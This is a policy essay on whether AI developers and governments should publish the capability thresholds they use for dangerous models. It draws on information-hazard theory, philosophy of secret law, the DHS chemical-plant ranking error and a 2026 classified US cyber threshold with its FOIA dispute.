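A list of broad fields reveals very little. Bostrom warns against assuming that public facts are safe to repeat, because each mention can make an idea more prominent. His warning is fair for obscure ideas, but one more framework with a heading on biology can hardly make biology more prominent.

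A list of specific routes is different, because some readers would learn from it. According to Lewis and colleagues, publishing something easy to discover does little harm if the likely attackers are few and highly skilled, since they probably know it already. But if the attackers are numerous and unskilled, many of them might never discover even an easy insight alone. Anthropic's threshold for known weapons concerns people with basic technical training, the group that would learn the most from a list of routes. In cyber, even more people could act on a tip, because a single person can exploit a flaw.

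Defenders also benefit from naming, but some need more detail than others. Voters and funders can use the broad fields to decide whether a danger deserves money. The maintainers of a vulnerable program need to know the exact flaw, but a company can tell them privately, as OpenAI did with the flaws Astra found. So publishing specific routes adds the most risk, and it adds little benefit when the company knows which defenders to contact. But the company often won't know, and it may not think to contact a laboratory that could have developed a treatment.

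Hiding the list can also attract attention. Bostrom points out that an adversary who notices the concealment may infer that the hidden idea is valuable. His example is *Spycatcher*, a rather dull memoir by Peter Wright that became a bestseller after Margaret Thatcher tried to ban it. Lewis and colleagues add that a late attempt at secrecy can be worse than none, because attackers can learn from the public quarrel which approach the experts fear.

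How much a redaction reveals depends on the text around it. An attacker who sees a blacked-out page in a chapter on biology learns only that biology contains secrets, but if a single item is blacked out in a list of techniques, he learns where to look. A company could reduce this risk by deciding in advance to redact the same section of every report, whether or not the tests found anything alarming. This would also hide some harmless text, so the section should be as small as possible.

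Silence also has risks. Crawford, Adamson and Ladish warn in a guide to hazardous biological information that discussions may move to unregulated forums, where well-meaning people spread dangerous ideas out of ignorance.

No study from 2025 or 2026 appears to have measured whether public discussion of AI and biological weapons has already changed attackers' interest. Attackers rarely leave records, and al-Zawahiri's memo came to light only because a journalist happened to buy the computer that held it. AI companies may have the closest thing to data, since they can see how often people ask their models for dangerous help. But a rise in these requests after an announcement could come from students and reporters, and the companies cannot see what people do with models they have downloaded. For now, the claim that threshold lists guide attackers rests on a plausible mechanism and a few historical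 cases.

### Rules for deciding what to disclose

Biologists have argued about publishing dangerous findings for much longer than AI companies have. Lewis and colleagues recommend predicting hazards before the research starts, working out how much the information would help good and bad actors, and disclosing it in the way that most disadvantages the bad ones. They think it is a mistake to treat publication as a choice between openness and secrecy.

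They begin estimating the hazard by considering what the information adds to what is already widely available. A weapon usually requires several pieces of knowledge, and the hardest to discover is the most dangerous to publish. Information is also more dangerous if it can replace something an attacker lacks, such as money or equipment. They advise caution when it is uncertain how large the hazard is, because underestimating it would usually do more harm than overestimating it.

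They also warn that information can become more hazardous over time, for example when a technique it depends on is about to get cheaper. This complicates the idea that secrets should expire. A list of routes might be harmless when a company writes it but useful to an attacker three years later, when better AI models can fill in the missing steps.

Their cases show that caution can backfire. In 2013 researchers reported a new type of botulinum toxin but withheld its genetic sequence because they believed that no existing antitoxin worked against it. This limited the number of groups that could look for a treatment, which helped the mistaken belief persist until other laboratories obtained samples and found that an existing antitoxin did work. Lewis and colleagues set a higher bar for publishing a finding about a mouse virus that might have pointed towards a vaccine-resistant form of smallpox,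 because the worst outcome would have been a catastrophe for civilisation. Yet some experts credited even the mouse virus paper with prompting work on new drugs.

Convergence Analysis, a research group, proposes a quicker test for whether a piece of information deserves this much thought. The two criteria are "potency", how large an effect the information could have, and "counterfactual rarity", how unlikely people would be to come across it otherwise. The words "biological weapons" are potent but not at all rare, while a ranked list of routes from a company that has tested them could be both potent and rare.

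Atanda and colleagues, at RAND, turned such questions into a procedure for their own centre. Researchers fill in forms before, during and at the end of a project. They score the likelihood and the consequences of misuse from 1 to 5, and a five-by-five grid converts the scores into a recommendation:

- publish everything;
- publish without the hazardous parts, such as the methods;
- share the results only with selected readers;
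- do not do the research.

In the worked example, a project with a likelihood of 3 and a consequence of 2 falls into the group that can be published without methods or sensitive data.

The grid is least reliable for rare catastrophes, as Atanda and colleagues acknowledge. Probabilities of 0.01% and 1% can fall in the same box. If the event would kill a million people, expected deaths are 100 in one case and 10,000 in the other, yet both projects get the same recommendation. Atanda and colleagues advise extra judgment and more direct calculation for such cases, which probably include most of the biological dangers in AI frameworks. Their procedure also allows for an independent review body, but that body only advises, and the centre's leadership decides.

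### When anyone can publish

A less careful company can undo the precautions of a careful one. *The Unilateralist's Curse* (Bostrom, Sandberg and Douglas, 2013) considers a group whose members all want what is best for everyone, and any of whom can take a step that affects the rest. If each acts on their own judgment, the group takes the step more often than it should, because the most optimistic member can take it even when all the others decide against it.

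Suppose that publishing a certain list would do slightly more harm than good, and that each company has a 10% chance of wrongly concluding the opposite. A published list cannot be withdrawn, so one company's mistake is enough to cause the harm. With one company, the chance of publication is 10%. With twelve companies that make their mistakes independently, the chance that at least one publishes is 1 − 0.9¹², or about 72%. Real companies consult many of the same experts, so their mistakes would overlap and the true figure would be lower.

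*Response to the Unilateralist's Curse* (Armstrong, 2016) compares this to the "winner's curse" at auctions, where the winner may have paid too much because everyone else thought the item was worth less. If only one company wants to publish, it should likewise ask what the others have noticed.

Bostrom and colleagues propose a "principle of conformity", under which people give weight to the group's view before acting alone. AI developers could follow it by agreeing on a common level of detail for their frameworks. *The Unilateralist’s “Curse” Is Mostly Good* objects that history does not support the principle, and notes that Bostrom and colleagues concede this. People who ignored the consensus have sometimes been right, and a whistleblower who waited for colleagues to agree might never speak out.

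The curse also works in reverse. If twelve reviewers inside a company can each black out a paragraph, and each has a 10% chance of objecting to a harmless one, the same arithmetic gives a 72% chance that at least one of them removes it. The most pessimistic reviewer decides, so a company can redact too much without any bad faith if enough people have a veto.

### The decision to warn about mirror bacteria

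In December 2024, 38 scientists had to decide whether to reveal a danger that few people had considered. All known life builds its proteins and DNA from molecules with a particular handedness. A mirror bacterium would be made from their mirror images, so immune systems might fail to recognise it. In *Confronting the unprecedented risks of mirror life*, Adamala, Agashe and colleagues concluded that such an organism could cause lethal infections in people, animals and plants, and that nobody should create one. Most of them had been sceptical of the risk at first, and some had hoped to create mirror bacteria themselves.

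The accompanying *Technical Report on Mirror Bacteria* (2024) explains the decision to go public. It accepts that it would draw attention to a destructive possibility, and that publicity is not always the best response to a threat. It argues that publicity was necessary in this case, mainly because the people most likely to create mirror bacteria were well-meaning scientists who did not know the risk. Several funders had already supported work in that direction, and an accident could be irreversible.

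They also judged that a warning would give attackers very little they could use soon, because the technology was at least a decade away and would need a large budget and many skilled scientists. A reckless group would therefore struggle without help from legitimate laboratories, and a warning would make those laboratories less likely to help by accident. Waiting would have weakened this argument, because scientific progress was gradually lowering the barriers.

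Readers on the Effective Altruism Forum mostly welcomed the decision. One thought biosecurity had badly needed a worst-case example that people could discuss in detail, since secrecy made it hard for outsiders to judge how serious the risks were. Another pointed out that the economist Robin Hanson had raised the danger 14 years earlier, which makes the report more of an attention hazard than an idea hazard. The main worry was that if strict countries banned the research, it might move to countries with weaker oversight.

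Some of the scientists also worried that a warning would not be enough. In Think Global Health, they argued that restraint by scientists had to become lasting policy, because a determined attacker would be hard to stop once the technology was feasible. If governments fail to act in time, the group will have publicised the danger without securing the protection that justified publicising it.

These arguments for publicity are weaker for an AI company deciding whether to publish a list of the routes to harm it fears. The company worries more about deliberate attackers than about uninformed scientists, and the model that might help those attackers may go on sale within weeks. The case for publicity is stronger when the danger comes from developers themselves, because a small company that has never heard of a dangerous ability won't test for it and may release a model that has it.

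## What the public loses when a safety criterion is secret

The argument for hiding part of a capability threshold is that attackers could misuse it. But philosophers and legal scholars have long argued that people should be able to read the rules that affect them. Few of them had AI in mind, but most of their arguments can be tested on capability thresholds.

### Could the rule survive publication?

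In *Perpetual Peace* (1795), Immanuel Kant argued that an action that affects other people's rights is wrong if the person acting could not openly admit the principle behind it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy calls this a hypothetical test because the person only has to imagine making the principle public and ask whether the plan would still work, or whether everyone affected would turn against it.

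The test requires that a company could publish the principle behind a secret, not the secret itself, so it doesn't rule out every secret exam question. A company could announce, for example, that it withholds working exploits until the software's maker has fixed the flaw. But setting each cut-off just above the score the company expects from its next model would fail the test, because that plan works only while nobody knows about it. The weakness of the test is that the company runs it in private, so outsiders can't check that the principle it imagines publishing is the one it follows.

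The blog post *Publicity (I)* (2009) complains that Axel Gosseries's article in the encyclopedia leaves out Kant's later formula, which says that a principle is in harmony with both justice and politics if it needs publicity to achieve its purpose. Some thresholds need publicity in this way. A promise to stop at a certain level of danger can reassure the public, or persuade a rival to stop there too, only if they know the level.

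John Rawls argued that in a just society, citizens know the principles that govern their main institutions and know that other citizens accept them. Citizens can't accept a level of risk that nobody has told them about. Rawls was writing about the basic structure of a society, though, so his condition applies more to how many deaths count as a catastrophe than to how many hacking challenges a model must solve.

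Katarzyna de Lazari-Radek and Peter Singer reject the requirement altogether, arguing that it can be right to do something in secret that would be wrong to do openly, if the results are better. Brad Hooker replies in *Publicity in morality* (2010) that moral rules must be fit for everyone to know, teach and use to justify themselves to others. For AI thresholds, de Lazari-Radek and Singer's argument depends on whether the people keeping the secret are competent and honest, which nobody else can check if the secrecy is total.

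### Rules that nobody can read

In *The Morality of Law* (1964), the legal philosopher Lon Fuller imagined a king who tries to make law and fails in eight ways, one of which is writing a code and keeping it secret. Fuller knew that most people never read the statutes, but he thought publication mattered because the few who do read them can criticise them, and because officials can quietly ignore a rule that nobody else has seen.

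A company's own threshold binds only the company, which knows what the threshold is, so nobody risks breaking it by accident. Fuller's other two reasons still apply to a secret threshold.

Fuller allowed exceptions, such as secret research into a new weapon. *The Many Faces of Secrecy* reads him as accepting secrecy only in something close to an emergency, and only for measures that do not regulate how citizens behave. The model may have been the Manhattan Project, which had a clear purpose and an end. A government threshold that restricts what developers may release fits the exception badly, because it regulates behaviour and nobody expects the danger to be over in a few years.

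Christopher Kutz wrote *Secret Law and the Value of Publicity* (2009) in response to secret opinions in which the US Justice Department reinterpreted the laws on torture and surveillance. He accepts that a single secret rule can be legally valid, but he objects that people are supposed to be able to learn from the law where they stand in relation to the state, which they can't do when the law is secret.

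The Justice Department changed what the public text meant without changing its wording. A hidden cut-off can have the same effect. If a company promises to act when a model gives "significant" uplift but defines "significant" in an internal document, readers think they know what the company promised when they have seen only part of it. Kutz's objection is weaker while the promise is voluntary and stronger if a law obliges the company to follow its own policy, because the internal document then helps determine what the law requires.

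Secret rules are nevertheless common. Manes (2018) describes them in *Secret Law* as an entrenched part of American national security, where they govern surveillance, terrorist watch lists and targeted killings.

Lazar (2022), in *Legitimacy, Authority, and the Political Value of Explanations*, extends the argument to power exercised through computer systems. He argues that for such power to be acceptable, the right people must hold it and use it by proper procedures, and reasonably competent members of the community must be able to determine that both conditions are met. He is mainly concerned with opaque systems that govern people, but a developer that decides how much danger strangers should live with also has power over them. Publishing only a number would not meet this standard, because an ordinary reader couldn't tell what it meant. The standard doesn't require publishing an exploit,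 since people can judge who set a threshold, and how, without one.

### When a secret may be tolerable

Amy Gutmann and Dennis Thompson, in *Democracy and Disagreement* (1996), accept some secrets, provided that the public or its representatives have had a chance to debate whether to keep them and can revisit the decision. A town doesn't need to know the number plates of unmarked police cars to debate whether its police should use them. Similarly, a legislature could decide in public to keep exploits secret until there is a fix, dangerous laboratory methods secret indefinitely, and cut-offs secret no longer than the test is in use.

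*Secrecy and Separated Powers* argues that when a public process has produced a rule on openness, a president should not be able to override it by claiming a privilege to withhold information. By the same reasoning, an agency should not be able to hide a part of a threshold that the law had listed as public.

*Deep Secrecy* (Pozen, 2010) classifies secrets by how many people know they exist, what sorts of people know, how much they know and how soon. Secrets fall on a continuum from deep, where a small group of officials hides even the fact that it is hiding something, to shallow, where the public knows which information it is being denied. Shallow secrets do less harm because people who know that information is being withheld can ask for it, argue about it or sue.

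Most secrets about AI thresholds are fairly shallow, meaning the public knows that something is being withheld. The executive order that provides for a classified cyber threshold is public, and so is the existence of the secret threat standard that US nuclear plants must defend against. Anthropic has committed to disclosing every redaction in its public risk reports, which keeps those secrets shallow too. Google's alert threshold for cyberattacks is a little deeper, because the public knows that the threshold exists but not whether it is defined by a number.

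A secret can hide wrongdoing even when the public knows the secret exists. Jenny-Brooke Condon, a law professor at Seton Hall University, argues that scholars have paid too little attention to these "shallow secrets" when they conceal illegal government conduct. A company could likewise announce that it has redacted a cut-off and then ignore the cut-off.

In *Secrets and Leaks* (2013), Rahul Sagar doubts that the usual remedy for secrecy, letting someone trustworthy see the secrets, works. He argues that judges lack the expertise to second-guess officials about security. Legislators who see the secrets have to keep them, so voters can't tell whether those legislators are overseeing officials well. He concludes that leaks are often the most effective check, although leakers can have selfish or partisan motives.

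Ashley Deeks is more hopeful in *Secret Reason-Giving* (2020). Giving reasons in public can improve decisions, deter abuse and keep officials within the law. She argues that officials who must give reasons to a closed audience can secure some of the same benefits. That seems plausible if the audience can say no.

These arguments can be turned into questions for any company or government that hides part of a threshold:

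- Could it openly state its reason for hiding this part, and would people accept the reason?
- Does the public know that the hidden part exists, and roughly what it contains?
- Who decided to hide it, and was there any public debate about secrets of this kind?
- On what date, or after what event, will someone reconsider?
- Who has seen it apart from the people who wrote it, and how would the public learn that they objected?
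- Does it change the meaning of something the company or government has published?

A company can answer all six without revealing anything about the test itself.

### What publicity does in practice

Publishing a threshold does at least five useful things, and some of them survive partial secrecy much better than others.

**Notice to those bound by it.** A government can easily give developers notice of a secret criterion by telling them in confidence what they have to do. Giving notice is harder if officials also hide the cut-off from developers to stop them from aiming just below it. Developers then need to hear whether their model crosses the cut-off early enough to act on the result.

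To decide democratically how much risk is acceptable, voters need to know which dangers the threshold covers, how much harm counts as too much, and how likely that harm would have to be. Keeping test questions secret need not hinder that decision, but using words such as "severe" without a figure does.

To get proof that a company complied, outsiders need the cut-off, the result and the safeguard that followed. If the company withholds any of these, they can get that proof only if somebody they trust sees what was withheld, or if the company releases it later.

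The public needs to compare developers to check that they are treated equally, and a regulator could make that possible without publishing the test. Suppose it reported that model A scored 34 and had to meet the stricter rules, while model B scored 35 and did not. Readers would see that the difference in treatment needed explaining, even without the names or the test questions.

**Error detection** is the hardest to preserve, because a mistake can be anywhere, including in the parts with the best reasons for secrecy. It also requires someone with a motive to look. An American programme for protecting chemical plants provides some evidence of what happens when most of the people with that motive can't see the method.

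### The error in the chemical plant rankings

The US Department of Homeland Security (DHS) set up the Chemical Facility Anti-Terrorism Standards (CFATS) in 2007 to keep terrorists from attacking chemical plants or stealing from them. DHS published a list of 322 chemicals and the minimum quantity of each that a plant had to report. The minimum was 10,000 pounds for butane and 15 pounds for oxygen difluoride, which a thief might use as a weapon. DHS then estimated the risk from each plant and sorted the high-risk ones into four tiers, with the strictest security in tier 1. It did not publish its method, and it classified the values that separated the tiers. A plant manager could therefore check whether the plant had to report, but could not check why DHS had put it in a particular tier.

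*Critical Infrastructure Protection* (2013), an audit by the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which investigates federal programmes for Congress, describes an error in one of the models, which estimated the danger to people near a plant if terrorists released a chemical there. The error was in the model's data about such releases, rather than in its formula, and it made some plants look more dangerous than they were. When DHS corrected it in June 2011, about 250 plants moved to a lower tier, and about 100 of those left the programme. Some plants had probably paid for security they didn't need.

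Accounts differ on how the error came to light. DHS's inspector general found that Oak Ridge National Laboratory had noticed it and told the department in January 2010. The Washington Times (2012) reported that the programme's own staff discovered it in May 2010. Citing a memo by congressional staff, the newspaper said an official then made a "conscious decision" not to tell upper management. According to GAO, the programme's managers heard about the error in February 2011 from contracting officials responsible for running the model. Rand Beers, the under secretary in charge, said he first learned of it that June. These accounts may describe different stages as the news moved slowly up the hierarchy.

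It's also uncertain how long the error had been there. The law firm Kelley Drye reported in *Department of Homeland Security Issues Chemical Security Risk Rankings* (2008) that DHS had sent rankings to about 7,000 sites by June of that year. If those rankings already contained the error, it lasted about three years. Nobody seems to have noticed it for the first 19 to 23 months, and the rankings then stayed wrong for another 13 to 17 months while somebody in or around the programme knew.

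DHS acknowledged the mistake in a public notice, which the blog Chemical Facility Security News quoted in *More on CFATS Re-Tiering Letters* (2011). DHS assured plants that none would move to a higher tier and that many would move down or out, but it did not say how many or which chemicals were involved. The blogger had heard that letters went to about 400 plants. That larger figure probably includes plants whose risk scores changed but whose tiers did not.

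The audit also found a wider gap between the published rule and the hidden method. Under the rule, DHS was supposed to consider how likely an attack was, how vulnerable the plant was, and how bad the consequences would be. But the method treated every plant as equally vulnerable. It ignored the likelihood of an attack for about 90% of the ranked plants, and for the rest it used data that officials had not realised were five years old. Anyone who read the rule would have misunderstood how DHS ranked plants.

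Congress didn't catch any of this early. The House Committee on Energy and Commerce had backed a bill to extend the programme for seven years, but at a February 2012 hearing its senior Democrat, Henry Waxman, said, "We didn't really know how the program was working" (*Evaluating Internal Operation and Implementation of the Chemical Facility Anti-Terrorism Standards Program*, 2012). John Shimkus, who chaired the hearing, recalled that DHS had earlier testified that things were going well. An internal memo about the programme's management changed their minds after it leaked to the press in December 2011. This closely fits Sagar's account, though DHS had disclosed the ranking error months before the leak.

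### Would publication have caught it sooner?

The plants had a strong motive to find this error, because it was costing them money. Members of the American Chemistry Council, a trade association, questioned rankings that clashed with their own assessments or with the rankings of similar plants. They complained that DHS usually told them the matter was classified. If they had seen the calculation, they could have looked for the mistake.

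Outsiders also found plenty of errors once DHS let them review its method. DHS commissioned a panel from industry, universities and government, and officials told the U.S. House of Representatives (2014) that they had received the panel's report in October 2013. The panel found mistakes in conversions between imperial and metric units. It also found that population density was in the wrong place in a calculation, which made crowded areas come out as less threatened than empty ones. These errors had remained through six years of official use, including more than three years after DHS staff first learned that some of the rankings were wrong.

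DHS then revised the method and compared new rankings with old ones for a sample of 8,000 submissions. Only 35% kept the same ranking. GAO's *Critical Infrastructure Protection* (2018) concluded that DHS had strengthened its process for ranking plants since the earlier audit.

Publication might not have solved the problem by itself. Publishing the formula would not have exposed the 2011 error, because the mistake was in the data. DHS would also have had to release its figures for each chemical, which might have helped a terrorist choose a target. Publication also doesn't force anyone to respond. The public rules covered gasoline, and a trade association petitioned DHS to change this in 2009. Five years later, critics complained that the department still had not given a proper scientific justification. For at least the last 13 months of the delay, people who knew about the error didn't correct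 it or pass the news on. A duty to report mistakes to someone outside the programme might have worked as well as publication during that period.

Publishing both the formula and the data would probably have shortened the 19 to 23 months before anyone noticed the problem, because hundreds of affected plants had a reason to check, though nobody can say by how much. DHS could have had much of the same benefit at less risk by confidentially showing each plant its own calculation.

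But that only works for errors that hurt the plant. In October 2012 officials discovered that the model had left out population density for about 150 plants in places such as Alaska, Hawaii and Puerto Rico. An omission like that would tend to make a plant look safer than it is, so its manager has no reason to complain. The neighbours would have had a reason to object, but they had no access to the calculation. In this case, GAO reported that officials expected the omission to affect only about two plants and to change neither one's tier.

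With AI, the most dangerous error is also one that makes a model look safer than it is, such as a cut-off set too high. The developer benefits because it can release the model with fewer safeguards. A government that shows the cut-off only to developers therefore relies on the people with the least reason to report that it is too lenient.

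## The classified United States threshold for frontier models

Executive Order 14409, which President Donald Trump signed on 2 June 2026, provides for a classified threshold for frontier AI models. Officials have also refused to publish the rules for handling a model that reaches the threshold, although the order did not classify those rules. The Department of Homeland Security disclosed more when it regulated chemical plants. It kept its method for ranking the plants secret, but published the list of chemicals and the rule that plants had to follow.

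### What the order classifies

Section 3 of the order gave three departments 60 days to set up a classified process for testing AI models and a voluntary framework for reviewing them before release.

The testing process measures "advanced cyber capabilities" and sets the threshold at which a model becomes a "covered frontier model". The order assigns "such a determination" to the director of the National Security Agency (NSA), which spies on foreign communications and protects the government's most sensitive networks. The phrase most naturally refers to setting the threshold, though it may also cover deciding whether each model meets it. The director must consult other officials, including the national cyber director, who coordinates cyber policy from the White House. Officials may share their assessments with developers and researchers "as appropriate".

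Under the framework, a developer can ask the government whether a model it is building counts as covered. If it does, the developer can give the government access for up to 30 days before it plans to release the model to "other trusted partners". These are organisations, chosen with the government's help, that get a model early, partly so they can use it to secure critical infrastructure. The public launch may come later.

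The order has little legal force of its own. Section 3 doesn't authorise a mandatory licence for AI models, and the order creates no rights that can be enforced against the government in court. A developer that thinks officials misjudged its model therefore can't rely on the order to challenge them.

The threshold covers only cyber abilities. A model that could help an amateur make a biological weapon, but couldn't hack anything, would not reach it. This narrow scope weakens the case for keeping the test items secret indefinitely, since cyber secrets usually expire sooner than biological ones.

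*Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a Congressional Research Service report, warned that the scheme could leave gaps if developers decline to take part, officials draw the criteria too narrowly, or the review is too short to find the risks.

### Restrictions before the threshold

A week after the signing, the *Wall Street Journal* reported that officials had told the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the Commerce Department's AI testing unit, to pause its public reports on AI models while the government implemented the order. Officials were increasingly worried that people could misuse advanced models for cyberattacks or biological weapons, according to Gizmodo's summary of the story, *White House Defangs AI-Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time*. CAISI would keep testing models and working with other agencies. The *Journal*'s story relied on unnamed sources,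 and the White House neither confirmed nor denied it in a statement to the newspaper.

Ted Budd, a Republican senator from North Carolina, responded to the reports by writing to two White House officials on 30 June. In the letter, which his office published as *Budd Calls for CAISI to Resume Publishing Research on Frontier AI Models* (2026), he supported the NSA's role but asked the officials to let CAISI publish "to the extent possible". He pointed to CAISI's research on security flaws in models from the Chinese company DeepSeek. This research helps American businesses avoid unsafe software. A complete halt would also cover such research. Security is a poor reason to withhold it, because anyone, including an attacker, can download DeepSeek's open models and test them.

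The government also began to restrict particular models. On 12 June the Bureau of Industry and Security, the Commerce Department office that runs export controls, ordered Anthropic to stop foreign nationals from using Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5. Anthropic had 90 minutes to comply, according to Protect Democracy's *Complaint* (2026), which opened a lawsuit over the framework. The company had no reliable way to check users' nationality in real time, so it switched off both models for everyone. The government let a set of trusted partners use Mythos 5 again on 26 June and lifted all the controls on 30 June. It did not disclose who the partners were or how it chose them.

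At first, officials did not disclose the security concern behind the directive either. They later described it as a narrow jailbreak, a way to trick a model past its restrictions. Transformer's *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear* called the decision arbitrary because it was not based on a formal testing process or an agreed threshold. The directive's legal basis was export control law, not the executive order, whose threshold was not due until August.

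On 26 June OpenAI limited its new model, GPT-5.6, to a small group of partners at the government's request. It released the model more widely on 9 July.

### The framework that companies could not copy

On 3 August a White House official told Axios that the framework had been complete by the deadline, but declined to describe its contents. The official said that being unclassified "doesn't mean we are going to broadcast them to everyone" (*White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors*, 2026).

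The next day, officials previewed the framework to companies including Meta, Nvidia, Microsoft, OpenAI and Anthropic, according to *'Baffling': White House won't publicly release AI model evaluation framework* (Forlini, 2026). Anthropic, OpenAI and Google had already commented on a draft. People at the meeting could not scan or photograph the final document, so the companies have had to work largely from memory, according to a September Axios *Scoop* (2026).

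Most of what outsiders know about the framework's contents comes from unnamed people briefed on the White House meetings. They told Axios, in an earlier *Scoop* (2026), that the framework defines a covered frontier model as a closed model (one that people can use but not download) with state-of-the-art capabilities and national security risks, but does not clearly define either condition. The framework exempts open models, though Mitchell (2026), in *SCOOP*, reported that officials were considering including them. During the 30-day review, models would stay in a high-security environment with detailed logs of who used them. Officials from several parts of the administration would carry out the review, and they encouraged companies to submit models that were nearly ready for release.

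If these accounts are right, the framework's definition is much vaguer than a tested cyber threshold. The NSA's classified cut-off may be more precise, or there may be no precise cut-off. One person familiar with the framework told Axios that the government was in effect telling developers they would know when they were making a frontier model: "you know what I mean".

Officials could have explained the rules to developers in confidence, but a month after the briefing, sources told Axios it was still unclear how companies should approach the government, who would review their models, and which models were covered.

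Members of Congress have also had trouble getting answers. On 3 August five U.S. senators sent the administration nine requests for information (U.S. Senate, 2026). They asked what standards it used, which laws authorised it to restrict models, and how a company could contest a decision. They also asked how officials would tell an isolated jailbreak from an unacceptable ability, and how they would treat developers with comparable models alike. The senators requested an unclassified reply within 30 days, with a classified annex if necessary. Gold (2026) reported in *Democrats press White House on still-secret AI framework* that two Democratic senators were still pressing officials in October, this time about the industry's influence on the framework.

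In a letter on 9 September, 28 organisations asked the president to publish the framework. Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026) and the Center for Democracy and Technology led the letter, and its signatories ranged from the conservative Americans for Prosperity to the consumer group Public Citizen. They accepted that the government might legitimately withhold parts of the framework, but wanted to see its standards, requirements, structure and operational details.

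### The lawsuit over the framework

The most serious attempt to get the framework published has been *Protect Democracy Project v. Office of the National Cyber Director*. On 7 August, the non-profit Protect Democracy sent Freedom of Information Act (FOIA) requests to the Office of the National Cyber Director, the Office of Science and Technology Policy, the Treasury, and the Bureau of Industry and Security. FOIA requires federal agencies to release records to anyone who requests them, unless an exemption applies. Protect Democracy had received no records by 1 September, when it sued all four agencies.

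Protect Democracy asked for the framework's text, its legal authority, and the names of the companies involved. It requested the same records about GOLD EAGLE, a clearinghouse set up under the order to coordinate finding and fixing software flaws. It argued in its *Memorandum of Points and Authorities in Support of Plaintiff's Motion* (2026) that the order classifies only the benchmarking method, and that the public needed the other records quickly because new models were already going through the review.

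Protect Democracy's request expressly excluded the classified benchmarks and thresholds, so even if the group wins everything it asked for, the public won't know how capable a model has to be to count as covered.

In a joint status report filed on 15 September, the two sides agreed to narrow the request to four categories: the framework's text, documents identifying the trusted partners, the terms of GOLD EAGLE that officials had given to AI companies, and records of the legal authority for both schemes. But on 30 October the Office of the National Cyber Director declined to produce the key documents, as The Information reported in *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework*. The office, writing for all four defendants, claimed that every record they had found was exempt.

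The office attached a Vaughn index, which lists each withheld record and the reason for withholding it. Bot Mutiny's *White House Withholds All 30 Records on Its AI Pre-Release Review Framework* (2026) describes the 30 records, which total 60 pages.

| Records | Pages | Dates (2026) | Exemptions claimed |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Voluntary AI Framework for Covered Models" | 7 | 31 July | 1, 3 and 5 |
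| Draft of an executive order on AI security | 7 | 24 May | 5 |
| 28 emails and letters telling AI labs which trusted partners could have early access | 46 | 25 June to 17 September | 1, 3 and 4 |

Officials were approving trusted partners five weeks before the date on the framework. The first message went out the day before Anthropic restored Mythos 5 to selected partners and OpenAI limited GPT-5.6.

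In the index, the only record the government cited on legal authority was a draft of the order, written nine days before the president signed it. Another office, such as the Justice Department, may have a finished legal analysis, but the four defendants did not list one. They also did not list any terms for taking part in GOLD EAGLE.

Bot Mutiny found no court ruling on these claims as of 6 November, and none seems to have followed by early December.

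### What the exemptions mean

Exemption 1 protects properly classified information about national defence or foreign policy. The Office of the National Cyber Director claimed that disclosure could cause "grave damage to national security". This is hard to reconcile with the anonymous official's suggestion in August that the framework was unclassified. The official may have been wrong, or the government may have classified the document later, which US rules allow in some circumstances. But if it was already classified when companies saw it, everyone present should have had a security clearance, and nobody has said publicly whether they did.

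**Exemption 3** applies when another law forbids disclosure. The government relied on the Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015, which protects companies that share information about cyber threats. That law could cover a company's report of a new software flaw, but it less obviously covers a framework that officials wrote themselves or a list of approved partners.

Exemption 4 covers confidential commercial information. The government says officials derived the names of trusted partners from customer lists that companies had submitted in confidence. This seems plausible, since a developer would not want its rivals to know who its customers are. That explanation could justify hiding the names, but not the criteria for choosing them.

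**Exemption 5** protects certain internal communications, including legal advice, discussions before a decision, and communications with the president or close advisers. The draft order fits well. The framework is a more doubtful fit because officials had finished it and presented it to companies, and courts have generally not let agencies use the protection for internal discussion to hide rules they have already adopted. The privilege for presidential communications can cover finished documents, so it may be the government's better argument for withholding the framework.

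FOIA also requires agencies to release any part of a record that they can reasonably separate from the exempt parts. The Office of the National Cyber Director claimed that none of the 60 pages contained anything it could release. Protect Democracy (2026) had asked the agencies to state how much of each mixed document was exempt and how the exempt material was spread through it. Such a breakdown would be a useful test for the framework. It is hard to believe that every sentence of a seven-page document about a voluntary scheme would endanger national security if released, especially if some sentences repeat the published order.

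### What is documented, reported and unknown

The published order and the Vaughn index are better evidence than anonymous accounts of a document that nobody was allowed to copy.

| Question | Documented | Reported | Unknown |
|---|---|---|---|
| Which abilities count? | Advanced cyber capabilities | State-of-the-art capabilities and national security risks, without clear definitions | The tests, the cut-off, and whether the cut-off is a number |
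| Which models? | The order makes no exception for open models | Closed models only | Which models officials have designated |
| Who decides? | The NSA director, after consulting others | Several offices carry out the review | Who has the final say on a model, and whether a developer can appeal |
| Who gets early access? | Officials sent AI labs the names of approved partners | It is unclear whether foreign governments qualify | The partners and the selection criteria |
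| What if a developer refuses? | The order does not authorise a licence | The framework relies on companies wanting to stay in the government's "good graces" | Whether officials would restrict the model some other way |
| Does CAISI still publish? | A senator asked for publication to resume | Officials told it to pause | When, or whether, full reporting will resume |

The remark about "good graces" comes from a source quoted in Axios' *What Trump's AI framework means for China* (2026).

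### The case for secrecy

The White House has barely defended in public its decision to keep the framework private, and it did not respond when Semafor asked for its reasons. The case for secrecy therefore has to rest on the government's legal claims, the reported reasons for pausing CAISI's reports, and the usual arguments for protecting tests.

The government has a good argument for keeping the test items secret, especially if the NSA built them around software flaws that only it knew about. Hiding the cut-off might also stop developers from aiming just below it.

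Publishing the names of trusted partners could be dangerous too. If 40 companies had early access to a model that can break into well-defended systems, a thief with the list could look for the company with the weakest security and try to use its access. But this danger shrinks once the model is on general release. The public had been able to use GPT-5.6 for more than three months by the time the government refused to name any partners.

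The Congressional Research Service warns that federal systems that collect sensitive details about models and cyber threats could attract attackers. This is a good reason to hide where the government keeps unreleased models and exactly how it guards them.

Confidentiality may also persuade companies to take part. Developers can refuse to hand over an unreleased model, and they are more likely to refuse if their trade secrets might become public. CAISI's parent agency had earlier testing agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI that also did not provide for public transparency, but they did not include a classified threshold or government approval of early customers.

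### The case against it

Critics worry that officials could use secret criteria to favour their friends. The Center for American Progress, a liberal think tank, gives two hypothetical examples in *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*. The administration could give the Republican National Committee early access to a powerful model before an election while denying it to the Democrats, or a president could hold up one company's model while approving a rival's in which his family has invested. There is no evidence that either has happened. But the administration was already in a legal dispute with Anthropic when it restricted the company's models, and outsiders can't rule out favouritism without seeing the criteria.

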